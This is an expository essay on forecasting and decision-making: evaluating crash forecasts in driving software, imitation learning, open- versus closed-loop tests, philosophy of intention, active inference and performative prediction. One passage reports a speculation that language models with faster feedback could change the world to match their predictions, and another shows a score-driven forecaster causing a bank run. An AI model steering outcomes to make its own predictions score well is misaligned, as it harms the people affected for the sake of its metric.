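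The simplest correction is to score a conditional forecast only when its condition holds. This is fair, but it leaves some forecasts untested. If the car brakes whenever the forecast chance of a crash if it keeps going is above 10%, the forecasts above 10% are never scored. The software could report a 0.9 chance of a crash for every plastic bag on the road, and the needless stops would not lower its score.

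To check the 0.9, engineers first have to decide what it means, because the condition "if the car keeps going" doesn't specify what the van does. If both vehicles hold their speed and direction, geometry determines whether they collide. If the van's driver might brake or accelerate, the forecast also depends on how drivers behave, and 0.9 could mean that one driver in ten would get out of the way in time.

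A simulation can then test what would have happened if the car had continued at 15 metres per second. At that speed, it would have reached the van after two seconds. If the recording shows that the van was still across the lane three seconds after it pulled out, the simulation ends in a crash. If the van had cleared the lane after one and a half seconds, there would be no crash, and the forecast of 0.9 would look less accurate. If engineers repeat this for 100 occasions with a forecast of 0.9, about 90 of the simulations should end in a crash if the forecasts are well calibrated.

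This method's weakness is that the van's driver might have behaved differently if the car had kept going. Dauner and colleagues describe two ways to simulate the surrounding traffic, and both have this problem. In one, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car does. In the other, they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, which makes them unrealistically passive. When the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path, it scored 94 in the first kind of traffic and 80 in the second. The path was the same in both, so the 14-point difference came from the assumptions about other drivers.

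Near misses provide evidence from real traffic. Suppose the software often gives a 30% chance of a crash if the car keeps going, and the car does keep going. Even if it never crashes, the forecasts look more reasonable if it often passes within 20 centimetres of another vehicle than if it always has 10 metres to spare. Near misses are also more common than crashes, so the evidence builds up faster. But a near miss is a proxy for a crash, just as an arrest is a proxy for a crime. A skilful driver who leaves little room could have many near misses and hardly any crashes.

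Engineers can also compare the forecasts with what happened in recorded cases where nobody intervened. They might run the forecasting software in cars with human drivers, without connecting it to the brakes, and collect the cases where it reported 0.9 and the driver did nothing. These cases aren't a random sample, though, because some drivers were looking at their phones while others had seen the van's driver stop and wave them through. If only 60 of 100 such cases end in a crash, the forecasts may be too high, or the drivers may have had information that the software lacked.

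These checks are all less direct than reading a rain gauge, but they have different weaknesses, so we have more reason to trust a forecaster who does well on all of them than one who does well on a single simulation.

One uneventful stop is not much of a test of the 0.02 either, because "no crash" would also have been the likely result under a forecast of 0.2. Over 1,000 stops, the two forecasts are easy to tell apart, since one implies about 20 crashes and the other about 200. Whether braking was the right decision depends on how much it reduced the chance of a crash, which was 0.88 according to the two conditional forecasts, and on how harmful a sudden stop is compared with a crash.

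### Steering as imitation

A prediction of the steering angle a human would choose can be checked against a label, and for decades engineers have also used such predictions to drive cars. An end-to-end driving network takes camera images and outputs a steering command, without separate steps for finding the road or planning a route along it. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) traces the approach back to ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau described in 1988. That network could follow roads in simple surroundings. In 2005, Yann LeCun and colleagues demonstrated a network that avoided obstacles off-road. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues trained networks on a large set of real driving data to keep a car in its lane, and tried the system in a real car.

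This is imitation learning, which trains a system to output what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The training data pair each image with the steering angle the driver chose at that moment, and training reduces the average difference between the network's angle and the driver's. During training, the network predicts what a driver will do, like the traffic researcher's model of drivers at a junction. It differs from that model once engineers connect it to the steering column, because its outputs then affect which images it receives next.

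Suppose the network steers slightly too far to the right. The car drifts towards the kerb, and the camera now shows the road from a position that the human driver never occupied. He could easily have steered back from there, but the network has no recordings of him doing it, so its next error is likely to be larger.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage this can do. Suppose a program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and a drive consists of T decisions, each with a loss of at most 1. The program's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, this is because the first mistake can happen at any of T decisions, with a chance of at most ε at each, and can spoil up to T decisions.

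Suppose the program steers five times a second and makes a mistake once in 1,000 decisions on the expert's route. A one-minute drive has 300 decisions, so the program would average 0.3 mistakes if they had no lasting effect. If it gets every decision wrong after its first mistake, it averages about 41 wrong decisions. A two-minute drive averages about 149, more than three times as many in twice the time. Real drivers can often recover, so this is close to the worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that the T² growth does occur in some problems.

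Their correction, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects new demonstrations in the situations the program reaches. The expert drives first, and the program learns to copy him. The program then drives, and the expert supplies the steering he would have used at each point along its route. The engineers add these answers to the earlier examples, retrain the program on all of them, and repeat. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, and the program can learn to copy him well in the new situations too, the extra error grows in proportion to T instead of T².

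Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. The program chose a steering value based on a small image of the game, and each lap provided about 1,000 examples. With ordinary imitation, adding more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because most of his laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

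In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The ordinary imitator often got stuck up against an obstacle, where the expert had never been. A recording of the expert's play contains no label for that position, so someone has to ask the expert for one.

The problem also arises in handwriting recognition. In one test, a program read each word one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when it was trained with the correct previous letters, and 85.5% when it was trained with its own guesses instead, using DAgger. The gain is small because a wrong guess changes only one part of the program's next input, whereas a wrong turn changes the whole view from a car.

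### Matching a recording and driving well

Engineers can test a driving network in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare its outputs with a recording of human driving, and the outputs don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control the vehicle, usually in a simulator. Open-loop tests remain popular because, as *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out, testing a driving system on real roads is expensive and potentially hazardous. They are an adequate substitute only if the systems that match human drivers best also drive best.

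Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a simulator of urban driving. The networks differed in size, training method and amount of training data, from 12 minutes to 80 hours. The researchers measured each network's squared steering error on recordings of an automated expert, then had it drive to 25 destinations. Among the half of the networks with the lowest steering error, the correlation between low error and successful driving was only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a town where none of the networks had trained, two had the same squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 56% of its trips and the other 4%.

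They also examined two networks with similar average errors. One crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. An average over thousands of moments on straight roads can hide one large error at a junction.

Better recordings made the open-loop test more informative. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, which the expert then had to correct, and to 0.77 when they also included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These recordings show situations off the expert's usual path, so they test whether a network has learned to recover. A different score also helped. The researchers could identify the network that drove best in 10 of 12 comparisons by counting how often the steering was off by at least 10% of the correct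 angle, but in only 6 by using squared error.

Dauner and colleagues found a stronger conflict using recordings of real drivers. Their open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second path matches the human driver's. Their closed-loop scores cover collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort when the planner controls the car for 15 seconds. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Match with the human's path | Driving among replayed traffic | Driving among reacting traffic |
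|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following the vehicle ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which compares 15 plans | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which alters the later part of PDM-Closed's path | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open matched human drivers better than the other planners did, although its only inputs were the middle line of its route and the car's own recent movements. It had no information about other vehicles, so it couldn't have reacted to the van. People usually follow their lane, so predicting that they will gets a high score. When PDM-Open controlled the car, its small errors built up, and in one example the car ran off the road. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which greatly lowered its open-loop score even when the car drove safely.

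PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score, which measures how closely its planned path matches the human's, can double without any change in the car's movements. The simulator's steering controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so Dauner and colleagues trained a network to adjust the path after that point. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the driving score in traffic that reacts to the car fell from 92 to 58.

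These results show that a planner can get better at predicting human driving without getting better at driving. They come from a single simulator, which gave the planners accurate maps and the exact positions of other vehicles, so they don't show that PDM-Closed would drive well on a real road.

More recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on what the open-loop test measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested both ways. Their measure of driving was the score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. It multiplies the share of a route that a car completes by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one said little about this score. They report a rank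 correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. (The seven pairs of results they print give −0.14, which makes the relationship weaker still.)

A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. NAVSIM estimates what would happen over four seconds if the car followed a given path while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The car scores zero if it causes a collision, and otherwise its score depends partly on progress and comfort. The improvement therefore came from scoring a path by its estimated results instead of by how accurately it matched the human's path.

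For some systems, even this score did not match closed-loop performance. SafeDrive was the best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road and ranked third in the open-loop test, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost no points on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time. The comparison also covers only eight systems, and two runs of the same system on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points.

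Open-loop error may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo found that, within one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as data and computing power increased. The relationship didn't hold between different designs.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared the closed-loop driving of models that work with both images and text with their answers to three levels of questions about road scenes. The rank correlation with driving was 0.66 for questions about identifying what is in a scene, 0.60 for combining that information and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. A model's ability to explain what to do was therefore a weaker guide to its driving than its ability to identify what is on the road.

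Some differences between planners can't appear in an open-loop test. *WorkIng* (2026) compared two planners in simulated motorway roadworks and found that their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02. One drove more aggressively and got further along its route, while the other committed fewer offences for the distance it covered. In a replay, the recording fixes how far the car gets, so the test can't show this difference.

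Closed-loop tests have faults as well. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the results of these tests depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns a plan into movement. It recommends supporting any claim about driving with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which the traffic reacts.

### The same prediction and a different action

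Suppose two cars both predict a 0.9 chance of hitting the van if they keep going. One predicts that braking would prevent the crash, so it brakes. The other predicts that the road is too slippery for braking to work, so it swerves. They act differently despite making the same forecast for keeping going, because their forecasts for braking differ.

Liu and Jansson (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Prediction-to-Decision Gap*. They study controllers that plan a sequence of inputs, apply only the first, and then plan again with new measurements. Liu and Jansson ask when all the models of a system that fit the same data would lead the controller to choose the same first input. They show that agreement between the models' predictions for one fixed sequence of inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

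Accurate prediction isn't sufficient for deciding how to steer a boat. Suppose the boat has gone straight and nobody has moved the tiller yet. A push of size u will turn the boat by bu at the next step, but we can't learn b from the data. It could even be negative, meaning that the boat turns the opposite way from the push. Every model, whatever its value of b, predicts that the boat will go straight if nobody touches the tiller.

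Now the controller wants a turn of 1. It chooses u to minimise the penalty

½(bu − 1)² + ½ρu²,

where ρ is the cost of effort. The penalty is lowest where its slope, b(bu − 1) + ρu, is zero, so the best push is u = b/(b² + ρ). If ρ is 1, a model with b = 1 recommends a push of 0.5, and a model with b = −1 recommends a push of 0.5 in the other direction. They agree completely about what happens if nobody does anything and give opposite instructions.

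In their other example, the models' predictions differ but the first move is the same. The output at each step is the previous input plus β times the input from three steps back, and the data don't reveal β. The last three inputs were 1, 0 and 1. The controller wants the next three outputs to be 0, 1 and 1, and its penalty adds up the squared misses and the squared inputs. If u is the input it applies now and v the one after that, the next three outputs will be

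1 + β, u and v + β.

The controller can no longer affect the first of these outputs. The second doesn't depend on β, because the input three steps before it was 0, so the best choice is u = 0.5 whatever β is. The models give different values for the first and third outputs and for the best v, which is (1 − β)/2, but the controller will plan again before it chooses v.

Liu and Jansson trace any difference in the first move to two sources. The models may predict different outputs for the planned inputs, or different changes in the outputs if the inputs changed. The second difference has no effect if the plan already hits its target exactly, because nothing needs correcting. Models that predict the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs also lead to the same move. For the two cars, the predictions would have to match for braking and swerving as well as for keeping going.

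So the best data for prediction may not be the best data for control. In a simulation, Liu and Jansson fitted models to short records of 48 measurements from two kinds of test input. A nearly periodic input gave more accurate predictions than a random one but larger errors in the first move, and it produced the five worst runs when the models controlled the system. They chose that record length after comparing several, so the example shows that this conflict can happen but not how common it is.

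## Whether a decision is itself a prediction

A driver who decides to brake usually also expects to brake. Some philosophers conclude that her decision is a special kind of prediction, and some neuroscientists explain the movement of her foot in a similar way. If they are right, a forecast is much harder to distinguish from the action based on it in people than in a planner that scores 15 plans.

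Deciding to swerve can't just mean predicting that swerving would turn out best, because people often make such predictions and then do something else. A smoker may be sure that she would be better off refusing a cigarette and still accept it. The idea that a decision is a prediction has a more serious version, in which to decide is to predict what one will do.

### Losing a match and throwing it

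Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Either way, you expect to lose. You base the prediction on evidence, such as your opponent's better record, and the decision on what you see as reasons to lose, such as saving your strength for another match. The evidence helps answer whether you will lose, which anyone can ask about any player, while the reasons help answer whether to lose, which you can ask only about yourself.

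The same fact can be evidence for a prediction and a reason for a decision. If a gambler offers a player £10,000 to lose, a bookmaker who hears of the offer has evidence that she will lose. The player may treat the money as a reason to lose. So to tell a prediction from a decision, we have to know how the person used the facts, not just which facts they used.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives another way to tell a decision from a prediction. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct the word in his record, but the shopper can't fix his mistake by changing the list, because the mistake is in what he put in the basket.

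The two sheets could be identical, so nobody could tell them apart by reading them, just as nobody could tell what the bell curve was for. We would also check both against the same thing, the contents of the basket. Anscombe's example therefore shows that, besides looking for a label, we can ask which needs correcting when an output and the facts disagree. If the shop has run out of butter, the shopper may sensibly change his list, but he is changing his plan rather than correcting a false report.

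### The view that an intention is a belief

David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), and Kieran Setiya, in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), accept that decisions differ from ordinary forecasts but still count them as beliefs about the future. On their view, someone who decides to go for a walk comes to believe that she will go, and the belief helps to make her go. Velleman explains this by her desire to understand what she is doing. Once she expects to walk, staying at home would puzzle her, so she has a motive to walk. Setiya takes an intention to be a belief that motivates the action it is about without the help of that desire.

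This would explain why people usually know what they are about to do without observing themselves, and why "I intend to walk home, but I won't" sounds odd. But people sometimes intend to do things that they don't believe they will do. In Michael Bratman's 1987 example, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to ride on absent-mindedly, so he may well doubt that he will stop. A defender could reply that the cyclist intends only to try, or that his intention makes him more confident of stopping. The second reply means abandoning the claim that intending requires an outright belief.

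A belief can also make itself true without being a decision. An insomniac who believes she will lie awake may worry about it so much that she does, though she never decided to stay awake. Velleman and Setiya therefore need to say how a belief must make itself true to count as an intention.

A third objection is that, before she decides, the walker may have no more evidence that she will go out than that she will stay in, so believing either looks like wishful thinking. Paul Grice raised this worry about similar views in 1971. Velleman replies that she has support for the belief, because she knows it will come true if she forms it.

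That reply works equally well for the opposite belief. If she comes to believe she will stay in, she will stay in and be right. Either forecast would get a perfect score, so wanting to be accurate doesn't help her choose between them. She has to consider something else, such as the weather or how much she needs the exercise. So even if her decision is a belief, she still needs the reasons for acting that Hieronymi distinguishes from evidence.

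### Probabilities for one's own choices

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a long-running debate about whether someone who is still deciding whether to do something can also assign a probability to doing it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue against such probabilities. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. The debate is about whether she can think, while still choosing, that she has a 70% chance of ordering red.

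Spohn's and Levi's arguments use bets to measure probabilities. If someone thinks that rain is 70% likely, 70p is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. Spohn points out that this method fails when people bet on their own choices. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), illustrates the argument with numbers that also fit the diner. Suppose she prefers white but would order red for a profit of more than £4. She should accept a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she orders red, because she can order red and make £5. She should refuse one that costs £4 and pays £6, because a £2 profit isn't enough. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal a probability.

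Levi's argument starts from a diner who prefers red. She can win a bet that pays £1 if she orders red by ordering it, so she should be willing to pay any price up to £1 for the bet. If her betting price measures her probability, she must be certain that she will order red. Levi also holds that an option isn't available to someone who is certain that she won't take it. White is then no longer available, so the advice to choose the better wine rules nothing out. He thinks principles of choice should sometimes rule out an available option, so he concludes that she shouldn't assign probabilities to which wine she will order.

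Rabinowicz objects that she might accept the bet and then fail to order red, so being willing to do both doesn't mean she would be willing to take the bet on its own. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that accepting the bet and ordering red is a single option under her control. If she doubts she can carry it out, it isn't one of her options, and the example is no longer about deliberation.

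Rabinowicz and Hájek both have a stronger objection, that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would panic and his confidence would drop. Likewise, a bet on red gives the diner a new reason to order red, so it can't show how likely she thought red was before anyone offered it.

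Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that avoids this problem. The diner agrees on a price for a ticket that pays £1 if she orders red, without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. She therefore has no new reason to prefer either wine. If she thinks red is 70% likely, she would expect to lose 10p by selling at 60p or by buying at 80p. Only a price of 70p avoids an expected loss in both cases. If she judges such offers by their worst case, the price she accepts reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that this would seldom work in practice, because people are rarely so completely uncertain.

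The other main argument is that these probabilities are useless. Spohn says people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. Levi allows that the diner could have such probabilities, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Rabinowicz asks why she should give up a probability that does no harm. He also thinks it could be useful, because she needn't spend long considering an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose.

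Such probabilities matter more to a traveller in a well-known puzzle. He must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he believes that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. If he thinks he is 60% likely to choose Aleppo, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so Damascus looks safer. But as he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo begins to look safer. The cities look equally dangerous only when he thinks he is equally likely to choose either. Hájek points to a theory by Brian Skyrms in which people deliberate by repeatedly adjusting such probabilities.

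Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, try to reduce the disagreement about deliberation, part of which they think is about what to call a probability. They compare a person who is deliberating to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still spinning. The board showed a time before and will show one again, but nobody should rely on it now. Similarly, a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it may find new evidence at lunch and spend the afternoon thinking it over. During that afternoon, we could describe her as still 75% sure or as between opinions, depending on what we call a probability.

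The diner's forecast of her own order can be scored against the wine she orders. But a good score wouldn't show foresight, because she can make the forecast come true by ordering the wine she predicted. If a friend gives red a 70% chance without telling her, that forecast can't affect her order, so the friend's scores over many dinners can measure foresight.

### Being certain and still having to decide

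Hieronymi argues that people can be certain of what they will decide before they decide it. In one of her examples, a woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts the friend's judgement enough to be sure too. But she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to, so she hasn't decided.

In another, more fanciful example, a woman pays neuroscientists to use a chip in her brain to make her decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, shortly before 7:30, she decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and she goes. Hieronymi sees no reason why she must lose that confidence before she can decide to go.

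Hieronymi argues that the woman can decide on the adoption even though it is already certain, because a decision is pointless only when it has no influence on the outcome. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness and can do nothing to change it. Deciding whether to get the illness would be pointless, even though it is uncertain. The adoption is certain, but it will happen only because the woman decides on it.

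If Hieronymi is right, Levi is wrong to say that certainty removes an option. An opponent could insist that the woman who trusts her friend has already decided without realising it, but that is harder to say about the woman on the couch, who has just decided to stay there. The examples also show that someone can confidently predict what she will do without having decided to do it. Velleman and Setiya can answer that these predictions don't yet move anyone to act, so they aren't the kind of belief that counts as an intention. But then what makes a belief about the future a decision is its role in producing the action.

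Someone's prediction about herself can still be a good basis for a decision. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who knows that he won't finish a book review on time and so would do better to decline it. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White also rejects a complete ban on using such predictions, but he wants to limit their use. In his example, Pierre expects to let slip a friend's secret sooner or later, so he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is profiting from his own expected disloyalty. It would be different if Pierre acted on the same prediction to spare his friend the greater hurt of a later disclosure.

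### Moving an arm by predicting it

The central claim of active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, is that perception and action both reduce the difference between the sensations a living system predicts and the ones it receives (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023, *Predictive Minds*). The brain perceives by changing its model of the world to fit the sensations, and acts by changing the world, including the position of the body, to fit the prediction.

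Suppose a woman's elbow is bent at 90 degrees, and she needs to bend it to 60 degrees to lift a cup. On this theory, her brain first predicts the sensations she would have if her elbow were already at 60 degrees. But the stretch receptors in her muscles send signals that match an elbow at 90 degrees, so the prediction is wrong by 30 degrees.

Her brain could remove this error by accepting that the elbow is at 90 degrees, but then the arm wouldn't move. To keep its prediction of 60 degrees, the brain has to give less weight to the signals that contradict it. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, explain that this weight depends on precision, the inverse of the variance. In a simplified calculation, a brain that gives the signals nine times as much weight as the prediction would estimate the angle at 0.9 × 90 + 0.1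 × 60 = 87 degrees. With the weights reversed, it would estimate 63 degrees, and movement would have to close most of the gap.

The prediction reaches the spinal cord, where a reflex contracts the muscle as long as it is more stretched than predicted. The elbow might bend to 75 degrees, which halves the error, then to 67.5, and so on until it is close to 60. The sensations now match the prediction, and the arm stops. In *Predictions not commands* (2013), Adams, Shipp and Friston argue that the brain sends the expected sensations and reflexes produce them. On a more traditional account, the brain sends a command that specifies how the muscles should contract.

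This prediction has a label, because a camera can record the angle of the elbow a second later. But as with the diner's order, a good score wouldn't show foresight, because the arm moved until the prediction was right. Anscombe's test is clearer. The prediction worked like the shopper's list rather than the detective's record, because when the predicted angle was 60 degrees and the elbow was at 90, the elbow changed.

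Poth and colleagues report that researchers who emphasise the body's role usually interpret such predictions as setpoints, which are target values in a control system, like the thermostat's 19 degrees. If the room is at 17, that doesn't make the setpoint a bad forecast.

Other predictions in the same movement are more like the detective's record. If the woman expects the cup to be full and it is empty, her hand may rise too fast. She then learns that the cup was empty and adjusts her grip, because she can't make it full by expecting it to be. Active inference uses the word "prediction" for both cases, but we can still separate them by asking whether changing the prediction or changing the world removes the error.

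### Goals written as probabilities

Critics object that active inference renames goals as "prior beliefs", expectations the system holds before it receives new evidence. A thirsty traveller in a desert wants to find water but may expect to find none. If her thirst is an expectation of finding water, she seems to hold two contradictory expectations.

Later versions of the theory deal with this by using two probability distributions, one for what she expects if she follows a given plan and another for what she prefers. Suppose the left path gives her a 30% chance of finding water and the right path 10%. Her preferences are written as a 99% probability of water and a 1% probability of none. The theory compares the two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that appeared in the analysis of log loss. For the left path it is

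0.3 ln(0.3/0.99) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.01) = 2.62,

and for the right path it is 3.82. She should take the left path, because its expected results are closer to her preferences. (The full theory also gives her credit for reducing her uncertainty, which is left out here.)

The 30% is a forecast, and her experience on many similar paths could show that it was wrong. The 99% would be a terrible forecast for the left path, with an expected log loss of 3.23 compared with 0.61 for a forecast of 30%. But she shouldn't lower it to 30% when she finds out how rare water is, because it represents how much she wants water, as a utility function would, even though it is written as a probability.

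Defenders can reply that some of these prior beliefs are accurate. The body's "expectation" of being at about 37 degrees is correct for nearly all living people, since people whose temperature stays far from that die. This reply works well for body temperature, where the preferred state is also the usual one, but less well for the traveller or for anyone who hopes to win a race she will probably lose. Defenders also value having one mathematical account of perception and action. That may make the theory a better account of the brain, but it doesn't provide the evidence a forecast needs that the preferred outcomes will occur.

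The dark room problem is another common objection. If people only wanted to avoid prediction errors, they could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what a creature expects. People expect to eat, move about and meet others, so a person who stayed in the room would soon be very surprised. Poth and colleagues also describe the aim as reducing error on average and in the long run, which a few quiet hours wouldn't achieve.

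This explains why people leave the room, but only by assuming they have the right expectations. We can say that someone who goes to a party expected company, and that someone who stays in bed expected rest. To test the explanation, researchers need evidence of these expectations that doesn't come from the behaviour they are trying to explain. They can get some of it from physiology for body temperature or blood sugar, but it is much harder to find for a taste for parties.

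Kulveit and colleagues extend the theory to language models, suggesting that these models resemble active inference systems but mostly don't perceive the effects of their own outputs. A model's text can reach the internet and become training data for a later model, but in 2023 they estimated that a new generation was trained only about once a year. They expect that faster feedback could lead models to change the world to match their predictions, though they argue for this by analogy and don't test it. A model training on a fixed collection of text can reduce its error on the next word only by changing its prediction.

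## Checking whether a forecast changes its own outcome

A forecaster can improve her score by predicting better or by changing the outcome to make it easier to predict. The runner on the bench changed the outcome, and the diner could do the same by ordering the wine she had predicted. Some forecasters only have to announce a forecast, because the people who read it change the outcome for them.

### A bank run with two honest forecasts

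Suppose a newspaper's forecaster announces the chance that depositors will rush to take their money out of a bank this month. If she announces 10%, most readers leave their savings alone, and the chance of a run is 10%. If she announces 99%, readers panic, and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are honest, because each matches what she would believe after announcing it.

If she announces 10%, her expected log loss is

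−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.33,

and if she announces 99%, it is

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.06.

A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore announce 99% and cause the run. She hasn't lied and has nothing against the bank, and her record will probably look excellent. She has the same incentive under the Brier score, where the expected penalty is 0.01 for announcing 99% and 0.09 for the alternative.

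An honest forecast's expected log loss is the entropy of the outcome. A weather forecaster can't change that entropy, but the newspaper's forecaster can greatly reduce it by raising the chance of a run from one in ten to near certainty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956.

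So accuracy alone no longer determines which number to announce. An honest forecaster can announce either, and choosing between them means choosing whether the bank is likely to survive. If the newspaper's editor wants the bank to survive, she has to say so, because comparing past forecasts with past runs won't give the forecaster a reason to prefer 10%.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less, so the forecast looks wrong, just as a crash forecast looks wrong when the car brakes and avoids the crash.

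*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a harder case. A machine can predict what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see the prediction. If one test subject, Bob, sees a forecast of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower forecast, he does. Even with perfect information about his rule, the machine has no honest forecast to show Bob, because any number he sees will be wrong.

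The economist Oskar Morgenstern worried about a similar problem in 1928. A forecaster might adjust her forecast for people's reaction to it, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave a condition under which a correct public forecast still exists. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the outcome's dependence on the forecast must be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and bounded.

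A graph shows why this works for a probability. The announced chance runs along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 1. The curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so a curve without jumps has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the announced chance equals the resulting one. Bob's curve jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and never meets the diagonal. If his chance of doing the thing fell smoothly from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 0 to 1, some forecast would be correct.

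The theorem doesn't require the forecaster to reach this point by repeated adjustment. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read it that way. Suppose a wheat price of £120 would come true if announced, but each £1 added to the announcement leads farmers to plant enough extra wheat to lower the actual price by £1.50. If the forecaster announces £100, the price will be £150. Announcing £150 then leads to a price of £75, and announcing £75 leads to £187.50. The adjustments keep getting larger, but an announcement of £120 would still have been correct.

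Finding the correct forecast can be much harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

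Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, is more optimistic about finding calibrated forecasts. He proves that a forecaster can learn them efficiently from observed outcomes, even if the outcomes change abruptly as the forecast changes, because his method can choose between forecasts at random. For instance, the machine could toss a coin and show Bob either 49% or 51%. Bob would then do the thing half the time, and anyone who rounded the forecasts to 50% would find them calibrated. But they wouldn't help predict when he will do it, and Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts of this kind can be very poor.

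### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. The paper distinguishes two senses in which such a prediction can be the best one.

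Let S(p, q) be the expected penalty for announcing p when the true chance is q, as before, and let f(p) be the chance of the event after someone announces p. A forecast p is *stable* if

S(p, f(p)) ≤ S(r, f(p)) for every r.

In other words, given the outcomes that p brings about, no other forecast would have scored better. It is *optimal* if

S(p, f(p)) ≤ S(r, f(r)) for every r,

which compares it with other forecasts on the outcomes that those forecasts would have brought about. Under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is simply an honest one, with p = f(p). Both forecasts of the bank run are stable, but 10% isn't optimal.

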